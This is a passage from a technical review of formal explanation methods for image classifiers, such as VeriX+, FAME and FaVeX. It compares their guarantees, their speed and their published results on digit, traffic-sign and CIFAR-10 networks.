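| Original | A; or B and C |
| 1.2 times the original | A and B; or A and C |
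| 2 times the original | A and B |
| 2.5 times the original | all three pixels |

At 1.2 times the original radius, fixing only B and C is no longer enough, because A alone can lower the margin by 1.08. A guarantee for a large radius also holds for every smaller radius, though the explanation may then contain more pixels than it needs.

Wu and colleagues suggest computing explanations at several radii and showing them as one coloured map. For a handwritten 0, their map shows which pixels VeriX can free at a radius of 100% of the brightness range and which others become free as the radius shrinks to 5%. At 1%, the whole image is robust. The map shows how the radius affects the result, but using several radii multiplies the computation, and the user still has to decide which radius matters.

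The order in which pixels are removed is also a choice, and it affects the explanation. When Ignatiev and colleagues removed pixels from the top left corner to the bottom right, the explanations for a 1 and a 3 consisted mainly of the bottom of the image. They acknowledge that these explanations are logically correct but may not satisfy users. Removing the pixels far from the centre first, or the dark ones first, gave more natural-looking explanations.

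A weakness of this reply is that if an explainer tests the central pixels last, the explanation will tend to contain them whatever the network relies on. The explanation may look sensible partly because the user's expectations determined the order of testing. The orders in VeriX and VeriX+ are less open to this objection because they come from the network's scores.

Even with a good order, an image can have many minimal explanations. Wu and colleagues propose size as a rough measure of how trustworthy an explanation is. A smaller explanation is easier to read and rules out more pixels, but its guarantee is no stronger. In the three-pixel example, fixing only A guarantees the prediction as well as fixing both B and C.

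A more complete answer lists all the minimal explanations. Huang and Marques-Silva proved that these are exactly the minimal sets that contain at least one pixel from every group that can change the prediction. In the three-pixel example, the minimal groups are A with B and A with C, so the minimal explanations are A alone, or B and C. Programs can use this relationship to find one explanation after another. But the number of explanations can be enormous, and finding even the first may take hours on a CIFAR-10 network.

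Despite these choices, explanation size can help indicate whether a prediction is correct. For a small digit classifier, Wu and colleagues found that VeriX+ explanations averaged 177 pixels when the prediction was correct and 399 when it was wrong. A simple classifier using explanation size and the network's confidence told correct from incorrect predictions 82% of the time, on a test with equal numbers of both. These results do not show that the explanations help people understand the network better, a question Wu and colleagues leave to future work.

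### Explanations aimed at one rival class

A car that mistakes a stop sign for a 60 km/h sign is more dangerous than one that mistakes it for a no-passing sign. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the user choose one rival class, called the target.

ViTaX ranks the pixels by how strongly the target class's score responds to them, from most to least. It then uses binary search to find how many of the top-ranked pixels can change together, within the radius, without the target class overtaking the predicted one. For 1,024 pixels, this takes about ten verifier runs.

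The ViTaX guarantee differs from that of a formal explanation. ViTaX selects pixels that may change while all the others stay fixed, whereas VeriX selects pixels to fix while the others change. In the three-pixel example, with only one rival class and the order A, B, C, ViTaX selects A because changing A alone is safe but changing both A and B is not. VeriX can also select A, but its selection means that B and C can safely change while A stays fixed. The ViTaX guarantee also covers only the target class, so the prediction could still change to another class.

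This makes the published comparison between the two methods misleading. On traffic signs, ViTaX selected an average of 31 pixels in 47 seconds, while VeriX selected 765 in 1,536 seconds. For ViTaX, a small set means that changing only a few sensitive pixels is enough to lose the guarantee, yet Wang and colleagues count the smaller set as better. ViTaX is also faster partly because its task is easier, since it considers only one rival class and does not test each pixel.

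VeriX can give a user a formal explanation against one rival class by checking only that class. This would reduce the work per pixel, particularly on TinyImageNet, where each prediction has 199 rivals, but it would still require many verifier runs.

Wang and colleagues tested ViTaX on handwritten digits and letters, traffic signs and images from a taxiing aircraft, but not on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet. On their largest residual network, a handwritten-digit classifier with 693,802 parameters, ViTaX took about a minute per image using CP-Star, part of the NNV verifier. The source they cite for CP-Star describes a probabilistic analysis, so the results on residual networks are very probably not formal proofs, although Wang and colleagues call ViTaX's guarantee deterministic.

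## Can many pixels be cleared at once with cheaper checks?

Yes, but the explanations may include unnecessary pixels. FAME clears a batch of pixels with one bound calculation. On a small traffic-sign network, it took 7 seconds per image, compared with 185 seconds for VeriX+, and its explanations were slightly smaller. On a CIFAR-10 residual network, however, it took about half an hour per image and cleared less than half of the pixels. A second method, abstraction and refinement, still tests one pixel at a time but runs most tests on a reduced copy of the network, which cut computing time by 36 to 56%. Both methods are designed to return explanations that hold for the original network.

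### One bound for all the pixels

VeriX+ uses only the verifier's final verdict on each set of free pixels. The linear bound behind such a verdict also shows how much each pixel could lower the margin. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) uses this information to clear many pixels together.

For each rival class i, CROWN produces a linear function of the pixels that never exceeds the margin. Let Bᵢ be the value of this function at the original image, and let cᵢⱼ be the most that pixel j can lower it by moving within the perturbation radius. If only the pixels in a set A change, then

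$$\text{margin}_i \;\ge\; B_i-\sum_{j\in A}c_{ij}.$$

The program may free all the pixels in A at once if their contributions add up to no more than Bᵢ for every rival class i. Boumazouza and colleagues call this test an abstract batch certificate. Because it adds the contributions together, the test also accounts for pixels that are harmless alone but harmful together, as in the three-pixel example. Once CROWN has computed the linear functions, checking another set of pixels takes only a few additions.

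The two-input network from the explanation of CROWN shows how the test can fail. Its margin was at least −0.389x₁ − 6.722x₂ + 6.333, and each input could move by 1.5 from the point (0.5, −0.5). The budget is the value of this bound at that point, 9.5. Freeing x₁ uses 0.58 of the budget, but freeing x₂ would use 10.08, so the program can free x₁ but has to keep x₂ fixed. This explanation is valid but not minimal. The network is robust even when both inputs vary, so the only minimal explanation is the empty set, and x₂ stays in the explanation only because the bound is loose.

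On a deep network the bound can be so loose that a budget is negative. The program then cannot free any pixels at all.

### A knapsack with a limit for every rival

To get a small explanation, the program should free as many pixels as the budgets allow. This is a version of the knapsack problem, in which one packs as many items as possible without exceeding a weight limit. Here the items are pixels, and each rival class has its own weight limit and its own weight for each pixel.

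With a single rival, freeing the cheapest pixels first is optimal. In the three-pixel example, this frees C and B and keeps A.

With several rivals the problem is NP-hard, so FAME uses a greedy rule. It divides each of a pixel's costs by the corresponding budget and notes the largest of these shares. It then frees the pixel whose largest share is smallest, and repeats. Boumazouza and colleagues give an example with a budget of 10 for the first rival and 20 for the second:

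| Pixel | Cost, first rival | Cost, second rival | Largest share of a budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.3 |

The rule frees pixel 3 and then pixel 1, which together use 5 of the first budget and 11 of the second. Freeing pixel 2 as well would raise the first total to 12, so it stays fixed.

The greedy rule can miss a better choice. Suppose both budgets are 10 and three pixels would use (5, 5), (6, 0) and (0, 6) of them. The rule frees the first pixel, and then neither of the others fits, although the program could have freed those two together. The loss was small when Boumazouza and colleagues compared the rule with an exact mixed-integer solver on four small networks. In a single round, the greedy explanations were on average at most about nine pixels larger than the solver's, and the rule was 9 to 12 times faster.

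The FAME paper describes its method as the first formal explainer that needs no traversal order, the order in which an explainer tests pixels. This is only partly true, because FAME still ranks pixels, and a ranking is an order. Both FAME and VeriX+ compute their rankings from bounds, but VeriX+ does so once, while FAME recomputes its ranking as its bounds improve.

### Why limiting the number of pixels tightens the bounds

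CROWN's usual bounds allow for the worst case, in which every pixel moves in the most harmful direction at once. If the program frees only 100 pixels, its bounds need to cover only images in which at most 100 pixels change. FAME therefore lets at most m pixels vary.

*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how to compute a bound when an attack can alter at most m pixels. The lowest value of a linear function is its value at the original image minus the m largest reductions that single pixels can cause, rather than the reductions from all pixels. The same rule narrows the ranges of the hidden neurons. If each of 1,024 pixels can raise a neuron's input by 0.01, all of them together can raise it by 10.24, but 100 of them can raise it by only 1. Narrower ranges make more ReLUs stable and tighten the linear bounds on the unstable ones.

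In *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) found that, for few-pixel attacks, bounds of this kind made a complete verifier 1.24 to 7.07 times faster on its hardest benchmarks. Their attacks can change a pixel to any value, whereas FAME's pixels stay within the radius, so the gain for explanations may differ.

In the two-input example, letting only one input vary at a time shrinks the range of z₂ from [−13, 5] to [−11.5, 3.5]. Repeating the CROWN calculation then gives a budget of 10.25 and costs of 0.25 for x₁ and 10.15 for x₂. Now x₂ fits within the budget, but x₁ and x₂ together still exceed it.

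However, these bounds are valid only if the program frees at most m pixels. Increasing m allows a larger batch but loosens the bounds. FAME tries every m from 1 to the number of remaining pixels and keeps the largest set it finds. It then starts another round, in which all the freed pixels may vary, along with at most m others. When a round frees nothing, FAME tests the remaining pixels individually, using the binary search from VeriX+ with CROWN as the verifier.

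Each round's total has to include the amounts by which pixels freed in earlier rounds can still lower the margin. The pseudocode in *FAME* instead starts each round's total from zero. In the three-pixel example, it would free B and C in the first round and A in the second, although all three together can change the prediction. The actual program may not have this error. Anyone can check a finished explanation by running a sound verifier once more with all the freed pixels varying.

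### How far is the result from minimal?

FAME returns what Boumazouza and colleagues call an abstract minimal explanation. CROWN cannot prove that any pixel in this explanation is safe to free, but a complete verifier might. They define the distance to minimality as the number of pixels one would have to remove to reach the closest minimal explanation.

The program attacks the network to find an upper limit on this distance. For each pixel in the explanation, it frees that pixel along with those already free and searches for a counterexample. It can run all these searches in parallel. If it finds a counterexample, the pixel has to stay in the explanation. The other pixels are candidates for removal, and the distance is at most the number of candidates. VeriX+ then tests the candidates with Marabou, a complete verifier, and the result is a minimal explanation.

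In the two-input example, x₂ is a candidate because no attack can succeed on a robust network. Marabou would free x₂, so the distance is 1.

*FAME* reports a "distance to minimality" of 44 pixels for a fully connected digit network and 104 for a convolutional one. These figures count candidates for removal, and the actual distances seem to be much smaller, since the final VeriX+ run shortened the explanations by only 0.7 and 8.6 pixels on average. On a convolutional traffic-sign network, testing the 220 candidates took another 131 seconds and removed none. The single-step gradient attack therefore missed most of the counterexamples, and FAME's explanations for these small networks were already minimal or nearly so.

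### Results on digits and traffic signs

Boumazouza and colleagues tested FAME on four networks from the VeriX+ experiments, two for MNIST digits and two for GTSRB traffic signs. They took 100 images per dataset and excluded those on which the network was robust. The radius was 0.05 for digits and 0.01 for traffic signs, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the average number of pixels in an explanation and the average time.

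| Network | VeriX+ | FAME | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 in 13.9 s | 225 in 8.8 s | 224 in 13.7 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 in 56.7 s | 122 in 5.6 s | 114 in 33.8 s |
| Signs, fully connected | 313 in 56.2 s | 333 in 5.3 s | 333 in 9.3 s |
| Signs, convolutional | 338 in 185.0 s | 322 in 7.4 s | 322 in 138.1 s |

On three of the four networks, FAME's explanations were smaller than those from VeriX+, even though only VeriX+ guarantees minimal explanations. This is possible because an image can have several minimal explanations of different sizes, and FAME's search ended near a smaller one. On the fully connected traffic-sign network, the search ended near a larger one, and the final VeriX+ run could not switch to a smaller one because it only removes pixels.

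Most of the speedup comes from giving up the guarantee of minimality. On the convolutional traffic-sign network, FAME alone was 25 times faster than VeriX+, but only 1.3 times faster when the final VeriX+ run was included. On the fully connected digit network, the combined method took almost exactly as long as VeriX+ alone, although its explanations were a fifth smaller.

Repeating the rounds usually helped. On the convolutional digit network, explanations shrank from 190 pixels after one round to 122 at the end, but on the fully connected traffic-sign network they grew from 243 to 333. Later rounds should only free more pixels, so something else must have changed between the two measurements. Boumazouza and colleagues do not explain the increase, though they mention that FAME falls back on a binary search with CROWN when it finds no valid batch, which gives larger explanations.

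These four networks have only 20 ReLUs each, according to their specifications. CROWN's bounds are much tighter on networks this small than on deep ones.

### Half an hour on a CIFAR-10 residual network

Boumazouza and colleagues also explained 100 CIFAR-10 predictions by ResNet-2B, a residual network from the annual verification contest. It has two residual blocks, and its layer sizes imply at least 4,196 ReLUs. They used a radius of 2/255 and a data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory. The complete VeriX+ procedure consistently ran out of time or memory on this network.

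A single round of FAME took 51 seconds and freed an average of 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels. Repeated rounds took 1,935 seconds (about 32 minutes) and freed 476 pixels, leaving an explanation of 548 pixels. At that speed, explaining all 10,000 test images would take more than seven months on one GPU. The exact solver freed only 1.4 more pixels than the greedy rule.

These figures show how much the limit on varying pixels matters for a deeper network. But Boumazouza and colleagues also report that the full procedure, including the final tests of single pixels and some "safety checks", freed an average of 241 pixels, which would leave an explanation of 783 pixels, or 76% of the image. Testing more pixels can only free more, so the average should not have fallen from 476, and they do not explain why it did. The two averages may cover different sets of images, or the safety checks may have rejected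 some batches, which would happen if the program made the same counting error as the printed pseudocode. Until someone resolves this, 241 is the safer figure.

Nobody knows how far these explanations are from minimal, because no complete verifier has finished running on this network. Boumazouza and colleagues attribute the gap from minimal mainly to CROWN's loose bounds and expect α-CROWN, which tunes the slopes of CROWN's bounding lines, to reduce it.

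### Testing pixels on a smaller network

The other way to save time is to make each test easier. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) run the tests on a reduced version of the network, much as in the proposal for smaller Marabou certificates. Software verification has long used this technique, called abstraction and refinement.

To shrink a layer, the program computes the range of each neuron's output over the images it is testing. It then removes a group of neurons that behave similarly and adds their possible contributions to the next layer as an interval. If a removed neuron's output lies between 0 and 1 and its weight in the next layer is −0.2, it contributes between −0.2 and 0. The ranges depend on which pixels are free, so the program must build a new reduced network for each test.

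The reduced network outputs a range of scores for each class, and the original network's score always lies inside it. If the lowest score of the predicted class is at least as high as the highest score of every rival, no rival can outscore the predicted class in the original network. An explanation of the reduced network is therefore also an explanation of the original. The reverse does not always hold, because the reduced network's ranges may overlap even when no rival outscores the predicted class in the original network.

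As an example, add a third neuron to the first two-neuron network, so that the margin is

$$2.5-h_1-h_2-0.2\,h_3,\qquad h_3=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_3),$$

with x₃ between −1 and 1. Removing h₃ gives a margin of at least 2.3 − h₁ − h₂. Since h₁ + h₂ never exceeds 2, the margin is at least 0.3, and the verifier has proved robustness with two neurons instead of three.

Removing h₂ as well makes the lower bound too loose. h₂ can then take any value from 0 to 2, so the bound becomes 0.3 − h₁, which falls to −1.7 when x₁ and x₂ are both 1. In the original network, h₂ is 0 at that point and the margin is at least 0.3, so the apparent counterexample exists only in the reduced network.

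The program uses such false counterexamples to decide when it needs a larger network. It starts by keeping 10% of the neurons and tests the pixels one at a time, from least to most sensitive:

1. If the verifier proves robustness on the reduced network, the pixel stays free.
2. If not, the program takes a counterexample for the reduced network and runs the original network on it. If the original prediction also changes, the pixel has to stay in the explanation.
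3. If the original prediction does not change, the program restores another 10% of the neurons and tests the same pixel again.

The tests get harder as more pixels become free, so for the next pixel the program starts with the network size that last worked instead of going back to 10%.

Bassan and colleagues proved that this procedure, if it runs to the end, returns the same minimal explanation as testing every pixel on the full network in the same order. The proof assumes that the verifier can settle every test on the full network. If the user stops the procedure early, the current explanation is still valid but may contain pixels that further tests would have freed.

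### How much time the smaller networks saved

Bassan and colleagues compared their method with the ordinary greedy method, which tests every pixel on the full network. Both methods used CORA, the zonotope-based verifier. The first two rows of the table give the time for a complete run, averaged over 100 images per dataset. The last two give the explanation size when the program stops at the time limit.

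| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time, full network | 208 s | 1,838 s | 23,504 s |
| Time, reduced networks | 122 s | 1,181 s | 10,235 s |
| Time limit | 100 s | 1,000 s | 10,000 s |
| Pixels at the limit, full network | 409 | 449 | 502 |
| Pixels at the limit, reduced networks | 204 | 308 | 231 |

The faster method saves 41% of the time on MNIST, 36% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on GTSRB. This speedup also makes its explanations smaller at any given time limit, because untested pixels count as part of the explanation. Without a limit, the two methods should return the same explanation.

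The networks are larger than those in the main FAME experiments. The MNIST network is fully connected, with layers of 200 sigmoid neurons. The CIFAR-10 network, from the verification contest, has two convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones, all with ReLUs. The GTSRB network has two convolutional layers with sigmoid neurons and average pooling. Sigmoid neurons suit the method because many of them stay close to 0 or 1 and have very narrow ranges. When Bassan and colleagues used sigmoids in the CIFAR-10 network, the explanation at the time limit shrank by 46%, compared with 31% for ReLUs.

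The CIFAR-10 result is weaker evidence than it looks because the radius was only 0.001. Bassan and colleagues chose it because they had found that the network was not very robust. If colour values run from 0 to 1, this radius is about a quarter of one step of 1/255, so an ordinary image file cannot store any of the altered images. Even at this radius, the average explanation at the time limit contained 30% of the pixels. The small radius also favours the method because the neurons' values barely change, so replacing them with intervals adds little error. At a radius of 2/255, nearly eight times larger, the program would probably have to restore more neurons.

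The benefit also did not grow with network size. On three CIFAR-10 networks from the same contest benchmark, the savings were 29% for the smallest, 25% for the medium and 29% for the largest.

Choosing the network size adaptively helped most on MNIST. Under the time limit, the adaptive method gave explanations of 204 pixels, compared with 286 for the best fixed size, 50% of the neurons. On CIFAR-10, the adaptive method gave 308 pixels and a fixed 90% gave 311. Almost all of the gain on CIFAR-10 came from removing the first tenth of the neurons.

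Bassan and colleagues also checked two popular methods that select important pixels by sampling, without a proof. On CIFAR-10, only 3% of the explanations from Anchors and none from SIS guaranteed the prediction. Anchors took about a second per image, so explanations with a guarantee took roughly a thousand times longer to compute.

### What each method gives up

FAME's explanations are not guaranteed to be minimal, and the number of extra pixels they contain depends on the bounds. On networks with 20 ReLUs, they contained fewer than nine extra pixels on average, but on ResNet-2B the number is unknown and could be in the hundreds. FAME was designed to avoid testing pixels one at a time, but it still needed half an hour because it has to compute new bounds for each value of m.

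Abstraction and refinement does not make explanations larger if it runs to the end, but it saves only a constant fraction of the time. It still tests every pixel, and may test the same pixel up to ten times on networks of increasing size. It helps least with the hardest tests, where the margin is barely positive, because the program has to restore most of the neurons.

The published results are not enough to tell which method is better, because the two papers used different networks, radii and hardware, and neither tested the other's method. The methods could also be combined, with FAME clearing the easy pixels in batches and the reduced networks handling the rest. Boumazouza and colleagues call their approach complementary to Bassan and colleagues' but do not test the combination.

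### Reusing work and simplifying the network

A verifier can also save time by reusing results from earlier tests. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) does this when explaining traffic-sign predictions. The tests all use the same network and image and differ only in which pixels are fixed. If the verifier has proved that a combination of ReLU signs contains no counterexample when 100 pixels are free, the same must hold when only 50 of those pixels are free, so a later test can skip that combination. Binary search produces many such pairs of tests, each made up of a failed batch and one of its halves. Reusing results doesn't loosen any bounds, so it doesn't make the explanations larger.

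FAME's budget test is exact for some networks, such as neural additive models. These compute a separate score from each input and add up the scores, so the inputs cannot interact, as in the three-pixel example. For such models, *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) finds a smallest explanation, and the number of verifier runs grows only in proportion to the size of the problem.

Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, extend this to networks whose parts each depend on a few inputs. They prove that finding a smallest explanation becomes hard again in general, even when every part is small. The difficulty arises when parts share inputs. Suppose one part contributes −2 when x₂ is 0 and 3 when it is 1, while another contributes 3 and −2 in the same cases. The total is always 1, but adding the two worst cases, which cannot occur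 together, gives −4. If interacting inputs form small separate groups, the worst cases of the groups can occur together and the budget test is exact. On nine datasets, the resulting explanations were smaller on average than those from testing one input at a time.

All nine datasets are tables, such as credit records, rather than images. The layers of a convolutional network combine pixels from wider and wider areas, so the pixels do not fall into small separate groups.

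## What can be explained when the verifier runs out of time?

When a verifier times out on a pixel, it has neither proved that the pixel can vary safely nor found a counterexample. VeriX and similar explainers then keep the pixel in the explanation, although it may be irrelevant. FaVeX, a 2026 explainer by De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, marks the pixel as unknown and lets it vary in later tests. On CNN-7, a certified network with about 230,000 ReLUs, this change cut the time per CIFAR-10 image from seven hours to under two. FaVeX also found counterexamples for 467 pixels per image, while the usual procedure found none. The explanations still covered about 72% of the image. These averages come from only three images.

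### How one timeout leads to hundreds

Suppose the margin is 1.1 and each of ten pixels can lower it by up to 0.2, with the effects adding up. Any five pixels can vary safely, because the margin stays at 0.1 or more, but varying any six can change the prediction. Suppose also that the bounds the verifier can compute within its time limit are loose and allow a drop of 0.3 per pixel. The verifier can then prove robustness when three pixels vary, but not when four do.

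The usual procedure frees the first three pixels and then tests the fourth. The verifier times out because its bounds are too loose for a proof and no counterexample exists. The procedure then fixes the fourth pixel and tests the fifth, still with four free pixels in total, and the verifier times out again. The same happens with every remaining pixel, so the explanation contains seven pixels, although the verifier has found no evidence that any of them matters.

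FaVeX leaves the fourth pixel free after the timeout. The test of the fifth pixel also times out, so FaVeX leaves that pixel free too. When FaVeX tests the sixth pixel, six pixels can vary, and an attack can quickly find a counterexample. FaVeX fixes the sixth pixel and finds counterexamples for the remaining four in the same way. The explanation still contains seven pixels, but two tests time out instead of seven.

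The usual procedure is slow because each test adds one pixel to a set that the verifier could barely prove safe. If the bounds are loose, that set is still far from any counterexample. Letting the undecided pixels vary brings later tests closer to a counterexample.

### Invariant, counterfactual or unknown

Write v(A) for the verifier's answer when the pixels in a set A can vary and all the others are fixed. The answer is 1 for a proof, −1 for a counterexample and 0 if the verifier cannot decide. De Palma and colleagues divide the pixels into invariants R, unknowns U and counterfactuals C, so that

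$$v(R)=1,\qquad v(R\cup U)=0,\qquad v(R\cup U\cup\{i\})=-1\ \text{ for every } i\in C .$$

De Palma and colleagues define a verifier-optimal explanation by dividing the pixels into invariants, unknowns and counterfactuals. The verifier can prove that the prediction stays the same when all the invariants vary together, but not when any other pixel is added to them. If the unknowns vary as well, the verifier can neither prove robustness nor find a counterexample. If any one counterfactual pixel also varies, the verifier finds a counterexample. The unknowns and counterfactuals together form the explanation.

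A different verifier or a longer time limit can give a different explanation. A complete verifier with unlimited time leaves no unknowns, so the result is an ordinary minimal explanation.

De Palma and colleagues illustrate the definition with a small network trained on a breast cancer dataset. The network has nine inputs, each of which may change by up to 0.6, and the explainer tests them in order.

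| Input | Usual procedure | FaVeX's definition |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ to x₅ | proved, stay free | proved, invariant |
| x₆ | counterexample, fixed | counterexample, counterfactual |
| x₇ | timeout, fixed | timeout, unknown, stays free |
| x₈ | proved, stays free | counterexample, counterfactual |
| x₉ | timeout, fixed | counterexample, counterfactual |

The usual explanation consists of x₆, x₇ and x₉. The new one also includes x₈, because the verifier finds a counterexample when x₈ varies while x₇ is free. De Palma and colleagues accept that this can make explanations larger, but argue that the new ones are more informative because they separate the inputs with a counterexample from those without one.

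However, x₈ also shows that a counterfactual input may be unnecessary. The usual procedure proved that x₈ can vary together with x₁ to x₅ as long as x₇ is fixed, and x₇ is part of both explanations. The verifier could therefore have added x₈ to the invariants, so this example does not satisfy the last requirement of the definition. The explanation is still valid because the verifier proved that x₁ to x₅ can vary together. To meet the requirement, FaVeX would have to retest each pixel in the explanation with the unknowns fixed, which would bring back the tests that make the usual procedure slow.

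De Palma and colleagues do not discuss another consequence of the definition. If the network is in fact robust when the invariants and unknowns all vary, then the counterfactuals alone are a minimal explanation, because freeing any one of them allows a counterexample. In the ten-pixel example, fixing the last five pixels is enough. FaVeX therefore produces a proven explanation that contains a smaller candidate, which the verifier could neither prove nor refute.

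### Three ways to save time

FaVeX begins with the same kind of binary search as VeriX+, but gives each batch only a tenth of the time limit for a single pixel. Once a single pixel fails, FaVeX tests all the remaining pixels one at a time, because the pixels that seem least harmful come first in the traversal order and later batches would mostly fail.

Suppose only the first 512 of 1,024 pixels can vary. Testing every pixel separately takes 1,024 runs, and the binary search in VeriX+ takes 769. FaVeX takes 523: two for the whole image and its first half, ten for smaller and smaller batches from the second half, and 511 for the remaining pixels.

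FaVeX can also reuse the cases from an earlier branch-and-bound search. In the nine-input example, the test of x₈ split the problem into three cases by the signs of two ReLUs. The test of x₉ starts with those three cases instead of the unsplit problem. The verifier must still bound each case again, because the set of free inputs has changed, but it skips the larger cases that it split last time. A search that ends with 1,000 cases also bounds 999 larger ones along the way, so starting from the final cases can avoid about half the bound computations if the same splits are still useful.

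The third improvement makes counterexamples faster to find. After each attack, FaVeX keeps the image that came closest to changing the prediction. When it frees another pixel, it changes only that pixel in the saved image, trying 128 starting points in parallel. In the ten-pixel example, the attack on five free pixels has lowered the margin to 0.1, so changing the sixth pixel is enough to change the prediction. FaVeX uses this restricted attack only if a short ordinary attack has failed.

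### Can the verifier reuse proofs as well?

FaVeX reuses the list of cases but not the proofs that those cases contain no counterexample. The method from *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* reuses these proofs, known as conflicts, but only in tests that cover a subset of the images in an earlier test. When FaVeX tests pixels one at a time, each test includes images that the previous ones did not cover, so this method cannot help.

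Reusing conflicts made explanations only slightly smaller. Of 1,000 traffic-sign images, only 70 produced conflicts that a later test could use. For those 70, the average explanation found within the time budget shrank from 848.5 to 844.2 pixels. Reuse worked better on tasks where each test covers a subset of an earlier one. It sped up the search for the largest provable radius on handwritten digits by a factor of 1.35 and the verification of a spacecraft docking system by a factor of 1.92.

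Another approach stores a template, a box of neuron values at a middle layer for which the verifier has already proved that the prediction cannot change. If a later test produces only values inside the box, the verifier can skip the remaining layers. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) studies when this saves time. Suppose a network has seven layers, the template sits after the second, and building and checking templates adds 10% to the normal running time. If 80% of the tests fit the template, verification is about 1.9 times faster. If only 10% fit, it is about 3% slower.

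A template must treat a neuron as unstable if it is unstable in any of the tests the template covers. If different tests make different neurons unstable, the template ends up with so many unstable neurons that its bounds are too loose for a proof. Das and colleagues found that the share of tests that fit a template varied widely between networks, training methods and kinds of change. Their tool, FastCert, first samples a few tests to see whether templates are likely to help, and skips them if not. It was on average 1.13 times faster than the earlier template method.

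They did not compute explanations. Templates may work poorly for explainers because the neurons' ranges widen as more pixels become free, so a box that covered the earlier tests may not cover the later ones.

### Results on CIFAR-10

De Palma and colleagues tested FaVeX with OVAL, a branch-and-bound verifier that uses the same kind of bounds as α,β-CROWN. The table shows the average time per CIFAR-10 image as they added each improvement. The small network is fully connected and has 100 ReLUs. CNN-3, a narrower three-layer version of CNN-7, has about 24,600. The results for the small network use the usual definition, and those for both convolutional networks use the new one.

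| Method | Small network, 2/255 | CNN-3, 8/255 | CNN-7, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel at a time | 468 s | 1,288 s | 6,869 s |
| Binary search | 198 s | 1,367 s | 8,284 s |
| Binary search, reused cases | 111 s | 1,374 s | 8,231 s |
| The same, with restricted attack | 25 s | 1,334 s | 8,305 s |
| FaVeX | 14 s | 1,151 s | 6,533 s |
| Images | 100 | 10 | 3 |

On the small network, FaVeX was 14 times faster than binary search and returned explanations of the same size. Reusing cases made the search 1.8 times faster, close to the expected limit of two. The restricted attack made it another 4.4 times faster, and switching to single pixels another 1.8 times.

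Most of this benefit disappeared on the large networks. Reusing cases made almost no difference. De Palma and colleagues attribute this to the number of ReLUs, which makes a split that helps in one test less likely to help in the next. The restricted attack did not help much either, probably because ordinary attacks already found nearly all the same counterexamples. On handwritten digits, where ordinary attacks found fewer, the restricted attack reduced the time for CNN-7 from 9,116 to 5,407 seconds.

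Binary search was slower than testing one pixel at a time on both convolutional networks, because most large batches failed. FaVeX avoids this by switching to single pixels, but on CNN-7 it was only 5% faster than testing single pixels from the start. That comparison used three images, so it is weak evidence of any improvement.

The new definition made a much larger difference. The next table compares it with the usual definition. Every row uses FaVeX, the same traversal order and a limit of 60 seconds per pixel.

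| Network | Definition | Pixels in explanation | Counterfactual | Unknown | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-3, 8/255 | Usual | 461.0 | 0 | 461.0 | 8,984 s |
| CNN-3, 8/255 | New | 462.1 | 210.4 | 251.7 | 1,151 s |
| CNN-7, 16/255 | Usual | 730.7 | 0 | 730.7 | 25,487 s |
| CNN-7, 16/255 | New | 733.3 | 467.0 | 266.3 | 6,533 s |

The results match the ten-pixel example. Under the usual definition, every explanation consisted entirely of pixels that the verifier failed to decide on. Computing explanations under the new definition was 7.8 times faster on CNN-3 and 3.9 times faster on CNN-7, and the explanations were almost the same size. On CNN-7, the usual procedure ran more than five hours longer per image and freed fewer than three more pixels.

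The reported times do not quite fit the description of unknown pixels as timeouts. If each of the 252 unknown pixels on CNN-3 had used its full 60 seconds, they would have taken more than four hours, but the whole explanation took 19 minutes. The verifier must have stopped much earlier on most of them, and De Palma and colleagues do not explain why. Running it for the full minute might resolve some of these pixels.

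### Which order works best?

FaVeX lets one pixel at a time vary, computes a lower bound on the smallest margin between the predicted class's score and any other class's, and tests the pixels with the highest bounds first. VeriX+ orders pixels by a bound on the predicted class's score alone. Suppose pixel A can lower that score by 0.1 and raise another class's by 0.5, while pixel B can lower it by 0.3 and does not affect the other class. VeriX+ would test A first, although A can lower the margin by 0.6 and B by only 0.3.

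On the small CIFAR-10 network, FaVeX's order reduced the average explanation from 223 to 204 pixels. On CNN-7 the difference was negligible, with 736 pixels for the VeriX+ order and 733 for FaVeX's. Only the original VeriX order, which does not use bounds, did much worse, averaging 945 pixels.

FaVeX can compute its order with α-CROWN or with interval arithmetic. The CNN-7 results in the tables use α-CROWN. Interval arithmetic gave slightly smaller explanations (729 pixels), found 513 counterfactuals instead of 467, and reduced the time from 6,533 to 5,100 seconds. The simpler method therefore seems the better choice for this network, although the comparison covers only three images.

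### What does an explanation of 733 pixels tell a user?

De Palma and colleagues call the features in their explanations pixels, and none of their average explanation sizes exceeds 1,024, so they very probably treat a pixel's three colour values as one feature. If so, the CNN-7 explanations cover 72% of the image. If they counted the 3,072 colour values separately, the share would be 24%.

The proof shows that the other 291 pixels can all change by up to 16/255 without changing the prediction, but not that the 733 pixels in the explanation are important. The counterfactuals give more direct evidence of what can change the prediction, but they still make up 46% of the image.

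De Palma and colleagues' suggestion that counterfactual pixels are more important than unknown ones is also doubtful. In the ten-pixel example, all the pixels have the same effect, and only their position in the order determines which are unknown and which are counterfactual. The order also matters in the experiments. On CNN-3, replacing the VeriX+ order with FaVeX's reduced the average explanation only from 469 to 462 pixels, but it reduced the number of counterfactuals from 262 to 210.

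For handwritten digits, the counterfactuals can be easier to interpret than the usual explanation. In one example from De Palma and colleagues, the usual explanation covers a large part of the image, while the counterfactuals cover a small part and show a recognisable change into another digit. They also show an explanation for a CIFAR-10 photograph, but do not interpret it. They did not test whether either kind of explanation helps people predict or correct the network's mistakes.

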